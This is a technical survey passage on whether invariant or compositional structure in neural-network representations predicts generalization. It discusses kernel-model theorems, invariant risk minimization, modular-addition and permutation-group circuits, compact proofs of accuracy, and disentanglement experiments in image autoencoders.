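The rows of C are the directions of the boundaries, b lists their offsets, σ is the noise in one measurement, t is the number of measurements, and Φ⁻¹ converts each probability in ŷ into a number of standard deviations. The formula works if the boundaries' directions span all D dimensions, which takes at least D tasks. It also needs some noise, because otherwise every probability would be 0 or 1 and would show only which side of a boundary the input is on, not how far it is from the boundary. If the network produces its probabilities with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve very similar to Φ, then μ is approximately a linear function of the activations. With many random boundaries, the activation directions for different coordinates also become nearly perpendicular.

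Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on problems with two coordinates. A probe fitted on three quadrants of the plane predicted the coordinates in the fourth with a median r² of 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a probe fitted on all four. However, the network had trained on all four quadrants, so the fourth was new only to the probe. The theorem likewise guarantees a decodable estimate only in regions where the network's probabilities are correct.

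A network can also compute the right function from a distorted representation if its readout compensates for the distortion. Suppose a network stores two numbers, x₁ and x₂, as h = (x₁ + 0.6x₂, x₂), which is the leaning code with a = 0.6, and its readout subtracts 0.6 times the second entry from the first. For every input, it gives the same output as a network that stores (x₁, x₂) directly.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse this freedom in networks with two linear layers, ŷ = W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output. They describe all the weights that minimise training error and prove that these allow almost any pattern of similarities between the hidden activations. This freedom remains even among the weights that also do best on a second dataset, or that best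 withstand noisy inputs. However, the weights that best withstand noise in the weights themselves all share one pattern of similarities, which the training data determine.

Braun and colleagues show that hidden activations can similarly vary in a nonlinear network trained to recognize handwritten digits. They changed the network's weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its answers on the training set.

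None of this contradicts Uselis and colleagues, because in their setting a new readout has to learn from each partial training set and so cannot be tuned in advance to a skewed code. A finished network has only one readout, which can be tuned to such a code, so the network may still generalize perfectly even if the directions in its representation are not at right angles.

### From structure to generalization

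For the opposite direction, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, start with an ideal representation and work out what a readout can learn from it. They study kernel models, where the features φ(x) are fixed and training adjusts only the weights w in f(x) = w·φ(x). After training, the model's output is

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, the coefficients aᵢ come from training, and K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) measures similarity. The representation is "compositionally structured" if K depends only on how many components two inputs share. A red circle is then exactly as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. A list with a separate entry for each colour and each shape meets this condition.

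Their Theorem 4.2 states that the output of such a model is always a sum of values, one for each component or combination of components that also occurred in training. With two components, the reason is simple. One can write K as a constant, plus s₁ for each shared component, plus s₂ if the inputs share both. Each training example therefore adds something to the value of its first component, its second component and its pair. Absorbing the constant into the other terms, the output on a training input is

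f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The last term, f₁₂, can take any value, so the model can fit any training data. But no training example has contributed to f₁₂ for a new pair, so the model's output for that pair is only f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

This is enough for some rules. To learn an ordering, for example, the model can give each item a rank and subtract the second item's rank from the first's. If it is trained on A > B and B > C, it can get A > C right.

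It is not enough for transitive equivalence, where the model must infer that A and C belong together because A goes with B and B goes with C. Take two classes, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}. The output should be positive for two items from the same class and negative otherwise. Suppose that the training pairs reveal the classes but leave out (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C). Correct answers on these four pairs require

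f₁(A) + f₂(C) > 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(F) > 0,

f₁(A) + f₂(F) < 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(C) < 0.

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F) is positive, but adding the two in the second line shows that the same sum is negative. Both cannot be true, so the model gets at least one of the four pairs wrong, however well it fits the training data. Replacing zero with a threshold θ leads to the same contradiction, because the sum would have to be both above and below 2θ.

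The representation in this example keeps the two items perfectly separate, and a readout could name either one. But it has no feature for whether they belong to the same class, and the readout cannot build one that works for new pairs. This failure is consistent with the sufficiency result of Uselis and colleagues, because their box structure guarantees that a readout can learn to name the parts, whereas transitive equivalence depends on a relation between parts.

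Networks that change their features during training can overcome this limit. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks from very small initial weights, which makes the features change substantially, and these networks generalized on transitive equivalence. Their hidden units developed identical weights for equivalent items, so what a unit learned from the pairs AB and BC also applied to the pair AC. Networks with large initial weights behaved like kernel models and failed to generalize.

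Even when an additive solution exists, training may not find it. One reason is what Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorization leak. Their example is adding two numbers between −4 and 4 when every training pair contains a 0. If the representation partly encodes whole pairs, training spreads the credit over the parts and the pair. Suppose s₁ = 0.4 and s₂ = 0.2. For the training pair (3, 0), the model then gets 2 from the component 3 and 1 from the pair, which gives the correct total of 3. For the new pair (3, 3), it gets 2 + 2 = 4 instead of 6. In general, if p different numbers play the role of 0 and average zero, as all the numbers together do, the model multiplies every new sum by

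m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S = s₁/(2s₁ + s₂) measures how strongly the representation encodes a single component. Here p = 1 and S = 0.4, so m = ⅔. With p = 4, m rises to 0.89. It equals 1 if the representation does not encode pairs at all, since S is then ½.

Another reason is shortcut bias. In a second task, a context cue determines which of two features gives the answer, "category 1" or "category 2". The model can represent this rule by assigning values to pairings of the context with each feature. In the hardest version, training leaves out every input whose first feature points to category 2 and whose second points to category 1. The shortcut of always answering "1" in the first context and "2" in the second is then right on two thirds of the remaining inputs but wrong on all those left out. The kernel models scored either 100 per cent or 0 per cent on the left-out inputs, depending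 on how strongly their fixed features encoded single components, pairs and triples.

Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on image versions of these tasks showed both problems, underestimating new sums and doing worse than chance on the hardest context task. However, the theory did not predict the exact size of the errors in the convolutional networks, whose features changed during training.

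### When learned invariance extends to new inputs

A network may also see a transformation on some classes and then need to apply it to others. Perin and Deny tested this in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024), using handwritten digits rotated in 45-degree steps. They trained networks on every digit at every angle, except for the upright images of one digit. The networks recognized new images of the digit and angle combinations they had trained on about as well as the training images, but did much worse on the missing upright digit. Training for over a thousand passes through the data did not help, but using more closely spaced angles did.

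Perin and Deny explain this by treating very wide networks as kernel models. Imagine N turned images from each of two classes, with labels +1 and −1, alternating around a ring. If the similarity of two images depends only on how far apart they are on the ring, the error on one missing image is

ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩.

The numbers λ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, one for each frequency of variation around the ring. λ_N is the eigenvalue for the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1. The denominator is the average of 1/λ over all frequencies. If the error is below 1, the output has the correct sign.

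The smallest case, N = 2, has four images. Let each image have similarity 1 to itself, a to both images of the other class, and b to the other image of its own class. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and 1 − 2a + b, and the last of these is λ_N. If the missing image has label +1, the results are:

| Similarity to other class (a) | Similarity within class (b) | Error | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
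| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | approaching 1 | approaching 0 | approaching 1 |

Moving the classes further apart lowers a, and spacing the angles more closely raises b. Both changes reduce the error. In the last row, the network represents all rotations of an image almost identically, as it would if its architecture were invariant to rotation. In every row, the other class is present at both angles, but the model does not learn from this that rotation is irrelevant. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks extend an invariance to a partly seen class only when the missing images closely resemble the ones they have seen. The theory leaves out changes to the features during training, which made generalization possible in transitive equivalence. But ordinary trained networks also failed on rotated digits. The experiments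 do not cover large pretrained models.

Another approach looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across several sources of data, called environments. Invariant Risk Minimization, a training method from Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), searches for a representation on which the same readout is optimal in every training environment. The aim is for that readout to work in new environments too.

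*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model of data in which invariant features have the same relation to a binary label in every environment, while the relation between environmental features and the label varies. If the observations are a linear function of these features, invariant risk minimization reliably isolates the invariant ones only if there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, a representation that also uses environmental features can satisfy the method's invariance condition and even have a lower training error.

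For example, suppose two environmental features average (2y, 0) in one hospital and (0, 2y) in another, with the same noise in both. Their sum averages 2y in each hospital, so its relation to the label looks invariant. In a third hospital, where the features average (−2y, 0), the sum averages −2y and points to the wrong label. If the training data had included the third hospital, only a combination that ignores both features would have passed the invariance test.

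In the nonlinear case, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training environments and adds environmental features everywhere else, as the gate in the matching-token network does. With 100 environmental features, their bound allows a version that differs from the ideal invariant predictor on at most about four training inputs in a million. Far from the training environments, this predictor behaves on almost all inputs like a model trained without regard to invariance. If the environmental features' relation to the label is strongly reversed there, it is almost always wrong. The theorem establishes that this predictor exists and almost satisfies the training objective, but not that training would find it. It still shows that near-perfect invariance across the training environments does not guarantee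 invariance in distant ones.

### Exact structure as a condition for generalization

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, make the strongest case for a close link between structure and generalization. They argue that a model generalizes beyond its training data only if its computation is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. For this equivalence, the architecture must be able to express the rule exactly, and the training data must single out the right rule from those the architecture can express.

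Rocha and colleagues' main example is a ReLU network, whose output is made of straight pieces. If it learns x² from inputs between −3 and 3, it continues roughly along the line 6x − 9 and outputs about 27 at x = 6, where the correct value is 36. By contrast, |x| is made of two straight pieces, so a network that has learned it on both sides of the corner extrapolates with almost no error. Rocha and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that extrapolation depends on what a network can represent exactly, rather than on how much data it has. They make a similar point about built-in symmetries, which hold exactly under the group's transformations, at any distance from the data, but do not protect against other changes.

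Rocha and colleagues also argue that a model that recovers the exact rule can identify which questions its data can settle. In one test, such a model identified the 56.3 per cent of distant queries that the training data determined. Groups of ordinary networks gave confident wrong answers to the same queries.

This view is persuasive for tasks that need exact numerical answers over an unlimited range, but many tasks require less. A classifier only has to put each input on the correct side of a boundary, which the leaning code did for every combination at a = 0.2. The view may also be circular. If structural equivalence means computing the right relation everywhere, exact generalization requires it by definition, but nobody can confirm it without already knowing that the network follows the rule.

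The argument also doesn't justify trusting a feature by itself, since Rocha and colleagues hold that an output is subject to the limits of every fitted component on the path that produces it, including the readout. Exactness in this sense depends on the whole computation and not on how the hidden activations are arranged, so it is compatible with the freedom that Braun and colleagues describe.

### How much finding the structure should change one's mind

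Bayes' theorem shows how far a necessity result can take us. Let G mean that a model generalizes and S that its representation has the structure in question. Then

P(G | S) = P(S | G)P(G) / [P(S | G)P(G) + P(S | not G)P(not G)].

Suppose that generalizing models always have the structure, so P(S | G) = 1, and that half of all models generalize. If 80 per cent of the models that fail to generalize also have the structure, finding it raises the probability of generalization from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4) = 0.56. If only 10 per cent of them have it, the probability rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05) = 0.91. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the size of the increase depends on how common the structure is among models that fail. Researchers can't learn this from a necessity theorem. They have to train many networks, see which ones fail, and count how many of those have the structure.

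Because a readout can compensate for a distorted representation, missing structure is also weaker evidence that a model fails to generalize. Suppose that half of models generalize, and that 60 per cent of those have the structure, compared with 10 per cent of the models that fail. If we find the structure, the probability that the model generalizes is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.05) = 0.86. If we don't find it, the probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.45) = 0.31, but it would be zero if the structure were strictly necessary for generalization.

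## Networks that learn group operations, where a guarantee has been proved

The theorems in the last section describe ideal representations or ideal training, so none of them guarantees anything about a particular trained network. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some small networks that learn a group operation, taking two elements of a finite group and outputting their product. This task is unusually well suited to proof because a short formula defines the correct answer for every input, the symmetries of the rule follow from the formula, and a computer can list every input. Addition modulo 113, for example, has 12,769 possible input pairs.

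### Adding by rotation

Addition modulo 7 works like a clock with seven hours: 5 + 4 is 9, which is two hours past a full turn, so the answer is 2. A network can do this by placing the numbers on a circle, a seventh of a turn apart, like the columns of the grid world. If a sits at angle x and b at angle y, their sum sits at x + y. The network can find that point from the sines and cosines of x and y, since

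cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

It then gives each candidate answer c, at angle z, the score cos(x + y − z), which is highest for the right answer. A second circle, on which each step is two sevenths of a turn, gives a second set of scores. For 5 + 4 they are:

| Candidate answer | 2 | 1 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First circle | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
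| Second circle | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Sum | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |

The second circle increases the right answer's lead over the runner-up from 0.38 to 1.60. With a modulus of 113, the lead on the slowest circle is only 0.0015, so a network needs several circles to answer reliably.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) found this method in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023). Larger networks may use it too, since *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) cites reports of similar features in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic.

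The hard step is multiplying the cosines, because a hidden unit in these networks can't multiply. It adds its inputs and applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that earlier accounts left this step unexplained, and argues that the hidden units together approximate an integral. A unit with phase φ computes ReLU[cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ)] and passes it to candidate c with weight cos(z + 2φ). If the phases are spread evenly round the circle, the contributions add up to roughly a constant times

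|cos((x − y)/2)| · cos(x + y − z).

The second factor is the score the network needs. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, which is irrelevant to their sum. When two numbers modulo 7 differ by 3, the first factor is 0.22 on the first circle, so the right answer's lead shrinks to about a fifth of its full size and small errors in the weights could reverse it. On the second circle the factor is 0.90, which is another reason for a network to use more than one circle. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how units that each use a single circle combine into a full solution.

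*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with cosine weights and random phases adds correctly modulo an odd prime, with probability tending to 1 as the number of hidden units grows. The theorem applies to weights chosen by hand. Training only approximates these weights, so a guarantee for a trained network must also account for the difference.

### Two readings of similar networks

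Permutations are a harder case. The group S₅ consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the product xy means "do y, then x". The order matters, so the inputs are the 14,400 ordered pairs of permutations. The networks studied here have a table of numbers for the left input, another for the right input, one hidden layer, and an output layer that scores all 120 answers.

Chughtai and colleagues extend the circle-based account to other finite groups. Rotations of the circle are 2 × 2 matrices, and the elements of any finite group can likewise be represented by matrices ρ(a) that multiply as the elements do. A representation is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller blocks. In their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its hidden layer to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace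 is largest when c = ab. For rotations, it is twice the cosine score above.

Chughtai and colleagues' main network for S₅ fits this description well in several respects. Each input table could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17. One belongs to the sign representation, which records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other sixteen belong to the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. When they removed the standard representation of ab from the hidden layer, the test loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from rating all answers equally likely. Removing the parts that represent a and b separately made no difference.

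Networks with the same task, architecture and training data learned different representations, and different numbers of them, when they started from different random weights. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that interpreting one network is not enough to understand the others. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines whether training discovers irreducible representations for every finite group.

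These networks also show grokking, meaning they fit the training examples early but get unseen ones right only much later. Chughtai and colleagues divide training into three overlapping phases, in which the network first memorizes, then forms the general circuit, and finally removes what it memorized. Accuracy on unseen pairs rises only in the last phase. Before that, a network can contain much of the general mechanism and still answer unseen pairs wrongly, so a researcher who found the right feature and predicted general behaviour would be wrong about the network at that stage.

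*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. It argues that hidden units test whether the product belongs to particular cosets, where a coset is a subgroup shifted by one element of the group. For example, a unit might test whether the product moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The 24 permutations in S₅ that do this form a coset of the subgroup of 24 permutations that leave place 1 alone.

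Suppose that y moves the object in place 5 to place i, and that x moves the object in place j to place 1. Then the product xy moves the object in place 5 to place 1 exactly when i = j. In an example from Stander and colleagues, a hidden unit receives 2i − 6 from y and 6 − 2j from x, which add up to 2(i − j). After the ReLU, the unit's output is positive only if i is greater than j. A second unit with the signs reversed covers the cases where i is less than j. Together they output 2|i − j|, which is 0 if xy is in the coset of permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1, and positive otherwise. Twenty-five such tests, one for each starting place and destination, are enough to identify any permutation of five objects. The unit's input from y is an invariant feature in the strict sense, because it is the same for all 24 permutations that share the same i.

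Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, and found coset structure in over 99 per cent of the hidden units. Removing the other units left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They explain the match with Chughtai and colleagues' traces as a side effect of the networks counting how many cosets the product shares with each candidate answer.

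Both teams had every weight, every input and a well-understood task, and both had run interventions that seemed to confirm their explanation.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The standard representation of S₅ acts on a four-dimensional space. This space contains five evenly spaced vectors, which each permutation shuffles just as it shuffles five objects. A hidden unit uses an ordered pair of these vectors, b and b′, and all the units in a circuit share one more vector, a. Each pair contributes

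−bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′]

to the score of candidate answer z, and the circuit adds up the contributions of all 25 pairs. Since ρ(x) and ρ(y) only shuffle the five vectors, one can relabel the vectors in the sum and get

−Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)].

The score now depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. Replacing x with gx and y with yh gives gzh the score that z had before, so the right answer leads by the same margin on every input. For example, if the five vectors have length 1 and their products with a are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the right answer scores 5 and the closest wrong answers score 3.75 on all 14,400 inputs.

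This account also reconciles the earlier two. Wu and colleagues prove that a unit's input weights have the form they propose exactly when the weights fit both earlier descriptions, meaning that they involve a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. Both earlier teams had described individual units correctly, but not how the units fit together. The new account explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one, called sign-standard. The smallest set of vectors that the standard representation permutes has 5 members, so a full circuit needs 25 units. For sign-standard, the smallest set has 10 members, so a full circuit needs 100 of the networks' 128 hidden units.

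Trained networks match this description only approximately. To find out how much the mismatch matters, Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. It works as follows:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealized network that follows the formula exactly.
2. It runs the idealized network on one input. Because of bi-equivariance, this gives the right answer's lead on every input.
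3. It calculates from the weights, for each input, the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones.
4. It counts an input as correct if the lead is too large for these differences to reverse.

In the example above, the lead is 1.25. If no score can be off by more than 0.5, the lead can shrink by at most 1.0, so the real network must be right. If scores can be off by as much as 0.7, the verifier does not count the input, although the network may well answer it correctly.

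A record of the program's run is a mathematical proof. It is called a compact proof if it is shorter than a record of running the network on every input. A false explanation can't raise the guaranteed accuracy above the true accuracy. It lowers the guarantee, because the idealized network it gives is further from the real one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test of explanations in general, since an accurate explanation gives a guarantee closer to the true accuracy and a simple one gives a shorter proof.

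### How many networks the proof covered

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, with a training sample 40 per cent as large as the full set of pairs. When run on every pair, the networks had a mean accuracy of 100 per cent. The verifier guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them, but its mean guaranteed bound over all 100 was 50.4 per cent, because most bounds were close to either 100 or 0.

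They inspected the weights and found that their explanation did not hold for another 45 networks. In some of these the vector a varied from unit to unit, and in others some of the 25 pairs were missing. The mean guarantee for the 55 networks that fit the explanation was 91.7 per cent. These averages imply that the other 45 got essentially no guarantee, and that about ten of the 55 got one below 95 per cent. For two other groups the explanation held for a smaller share of the networks, about half for S₄ and 22 per cent for A₅, the even permutations of five objects.

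The networks without a guarantee also answered the pairs correctly, so a guarantee of zero here reflects the researchers' limited understanding of a network, not how well it followed the rule. Wu and colleagues count the failed proofs in favour of their method, because those failures led them to networks that their explanation did not fit. The guarantee covers only whether the top-scoring answer is right. They also tried to bound the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well, but got no useful bound.

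The proof took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running all 14,400 input pairs. These times exclude constructing the explanation, which Wu and colleagues automated but ran several times per network, keeping the version with the best bound. The speedup has no practical use for S₅, where running every input is already fast, but it would grow with the size of the group. For a fixed number of hidden units, the time to run every input grows with the cube of the group's size, while the proof time grows with the square. S₆ has six times as many elements as S₅, so the threefold speedup would become roughly eighteenfold if nothing else changed.

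### How the earlier explanations fared

Wu and colleagues also built a verifier from the coset explanation, and it could not guarantee an accuracy above 0 per cent in any experiment. The explanation requires the two inputs to a unit to cancel when the product is in the coset, but many choices of weights satisfy this, and some would make a bad network. It also gives little information about the output weights and none about the bias, a constant that the network adds to each score. The verifier must use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves open. Chughtai and colleagues' account has a similar gap, since it does not explain how the ReLUs multiply matrices, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

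They don't treat this as a refutation, because a useless guarantee may only mean that the verifier's estimates were more pessimistic than necessary. A tight guarantee, however, is strong evidence for an explanation.

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with interventions, so Wu and colleagues repeated these on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups apart from itself and the identity, and a network cannot be using their cosets. The results were nevertheless much the same:

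| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right input tables | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace each ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Stander and colleagues had considered the last result especially strong evidence because the loss also fell, which the representation account did not predict. But the loss fell in the modulo 53 case too. An intervention supports one explanation over another only if the two predict different results, and these interventions did not meet that condition.

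A later paper makes the comparison a little less decisive. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden units in modular-addition networks, including those with several layers, respond to approximate cosets, which can exist even when the modulus is prime. If they are right, the networks for S₅ and for addition modulo 53 may have more in common than Wu and colleagues assumed, which could explain why the two networks react alike.

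### Features that capture only part of the symmetry

In the networks that Wu and colleagues certified, the features respect all the symmetries of the rule. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, show what happens when features respect only some of them. Their models are kernel machines, not neural networks, but unlike the kernel models in the last section, they learn features. These take the form of a matrix that stretches some directions of the input space and shrinks others before the kernel compares two inputs. Training alternates between fitting the predictor and updating the matrix to emphasize the directions in which the predictor's output changes most.

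The symmetries in this study are shifts, which turn (a, b) into (a + k, b − k), and swaps, which turn (a, b) into (b, a) and are sometimes combined with a shift. Neither changes the sum. With modulus 61 there are 3,721 pairs. Tomàs and colleagues trained on all of them except the 61 doubles, such as (4, 4), and tested on the doubles, where accuracy was 0 per cent. They then moved one randomly chosen pair out of the training set, and a machine with a Gaussian kernel, for which similarity falls off with distance, reached 98 per cent accuracy.

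Less data helped because the original training set was symmetric, with every pair's mirror image also in it. After training on a set like this, the feature matrix encodes little besides swapping the two numbers. A machine with these features can get from (3, 8) to (8, 3), but not to (4, 7), which has the same sum. A double such as (4, 4) is its own mirror image, so the swap connects it to nothing in the training set. Removing one pair but keeping its mirror image breaks the symmetry. When Tomàs and colleagues removed pairs together with their mirror images, accuracy stayed near zero however many they removed.

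Another experiment, using modulus 29, tested the explanation in the other direction. The machine started with a matrix that already encoded the swap and was trained on a random half of the pairs. It got a test pair right exactly when the pair's mirror image under the swap was in the training set. The features encoded a subgroup, and the machine generalized only within that subgroup's orbits.

The swap is a real symmetry of addition, and the features captured it. A check that the machine treats (a, b) and (b, a) alike would have passed, even though the machine got every test question wrong. It failed because its features respected too few of the rule's symmetries, whereas the matching-token network had a complete feature that the readout sometimes ignored.

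How sharply accuracy recovers depends on the kernel and the task. With a quadratic kernel, accuracy on addition was 62 per cent after 100 random removals and 91 per cent after 200. For multiplication, the Gaussian kernel needed about 20 removals to reach 98 per cent. Symmetric data does not always cause failure. When Tomàs and colleagues held out the pairs that one kind of swap leaves fixed, but started the machine with features for a different swap, it got all the held-out pairs right. Their results are experimental, without proofs, and they note that other models may behave differently on the same data.

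### Larger models

Wu and colleagues could prove a guarantee because they had a finite list of inputs and a formula for the right answer to each. Their proof also covered every weight between the input and the output. Bi-equivariance reduced the check of the idealized network to a single run, but by itself it doesn't show how far the real network departs from the ideal. To determine that, the verifier still checks all 14,400 pairs, though each takes less time than a full run. Wu and colleagues also derive a looser bound that doesn't require checking every pair, and a domain too large to list would need something like it.

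The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which applied it to one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. According to the paper, the main obstacle to scaling the method to larger models is small errors that compound through the proof and have no pattern an explanation could use.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to extend the method to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. Researchers had previously written each proof by hand. The new approach starts instead from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers many layers with one set of features. If εₗ is the largest possible error of this description at layer l, then

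εₗ = Kₗεₗ₋₁ + δₗ,

where Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input and δₗ is the new error that arises there. With K = 3 and δ = 1 at every layer, for example, the bound is 1 after one layer, 4 after two, 13 after three and 29,524 after ten.

Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same hidden unit, so the ReLU's output is not the sum of their separate effects. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only 30 per cent of the total feature strength at a typical unit. An added training penalty raised this share to 80 per cent, but the crosscoder's reconstruction error grew by about a fifth. The method still gives informative bounds only within single fully connected layers, not for the whole model.

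*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also seeks provable guarantees for automated circuit discovery. For large models, Barez and colleagues see a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safety, partly because the relevant computation may be spread over many components and long stretches of generated text.

Better bounds alone would not close that gap. The crosscoder proof is meant to show that the model's loss is low on its training data, a finite list of texts with known continuations. For stories outside that list, nobody has a formula for the correct next word, so a proof would have nothing to compare the model's predictions with.

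## Networks trained on part of a task and tested on the rest

When researchers can't prove that a network follows a rule, they can withhold part of the task from training and test the network on that part. If they also examine the activations, they can check whether the networks with invariant features are the ones that pass.

### Image models with disentangled features

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, ran an early version of this test on variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds it. The images showed simple objects that varied in properties such as shape, size, position and colour. Montero and colleagues withheld images in three ways:

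- **One combination of every property.** Training left out small ellipses in the bottom right corner at certain angles, which made up one of 243 blocks of combinations.
- **Every combination of two values.** Training left out all squares in the right half of the image, but included squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- **A whole range of one property.** Training left out everything in the right half.

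All the models rebuilt the missing ellipses. None could draw a square in the right half, whether or not training had included other shapes there. The models varied widely in how disentangled their representations were, but they all passed and failed the same tests. Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true value of each property, which is perfect disentanglement, and it failed the same tests. Disentanglement changed only the kind of mistake. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct position, while disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

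A harder task encouraged the models to represent properties separately by requiring them to change one property of an image, such as its shape, to match a second image. The representations became highly disentangled, but when training left out a range of property combinations, the error rose from 50 on training images to 346 on the withheld ones. Montero and colleagues conclude that the models generalize by similarity to training images. The missing ellipses closely resembled many training images, so a model could reconstruct them without combining properties it had learned separately.

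These failures could arise in the encoder, which might give an unseen combination the wrong code, or in the decoder, which might produce the wrong image from the right code. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) found that the encoder was already making errors, with its codes for withheld combinations shifted towards those of familiar ones. The same happened when they trained encoders directly to output the true value of every property.

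Unlike the match feature in the matching-token network, the features in these image models were themselves unreliable outside the training data. The models had alignment scores above 0.95 out of 1, so position had almost no effect on the number for shape in the training images. Position did affect that number for squares on the right, which were not in the training data, and no measurement on the training images could have revealed this.

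The same models could still draw some combinations withheld from training, such as rooms with a warm-coloured floor and a cold-coloured wall. Montero and colleagues explain the difference by which pixels each property affects. Floor colour and wall colour affect separate pixels, so a network can learn two independent mappings, whereas shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so the network has to learn how they interact. A model with group operations built into its representation, an approach similar to the definitions of Higgins and colleagues, also succeeded with floors and walls but failed when shape was involved.

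Other studies trace the failure to a different part of the model or find less of it. Tonnaer's thesis on linear symmetry-based disentanglement also reports poor generalization to unseen combinations, but some of the models encoded these combinations fairly well and decoded them poorly. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tested models that store each object in a separate slot, and found that such a model could even reconstruct new shapes after training on a specially designed dataset. Uselis and colleagues cite a study by Abbasi and colleagues (2024) in which CLIP models with more disentangled representations were more accurate on new pairings of attributes and objects.

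*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the literature as mixed, with gains in specific settings, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the relationship as still unclear. This is partly because studies withhold different amounts of data. A model that passes when one combination in 243 is withheld from training may fail when a quarter of them are withheld.

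### How later layers undo a disentangled input

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies how a network turns a perfectly disentangled input into a wrong output. The network receives two coordinates, x and y, and must draw an image of N × N pixels with one blurred spot at that position. Separate input units carry x and y, so the network doesn't need to disentangle them. The training positions form a square ring that leaves out the middle, so training includes every value of x and every value of y, but not every pair.

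The networks drew the spot correctly in the ring and mostly failed in the middle, where they drew several spots at once. Liang and colleagues tried several ways of encoding the coordinates, including a separate unit for each value and a single unit whose activation grows with the coordinate. All of them failed. If D is the network's output, its response to an unseen pair is approximately

D(x, y) ≈ D(x, average of the training y values) + D(average of the training x values, y).

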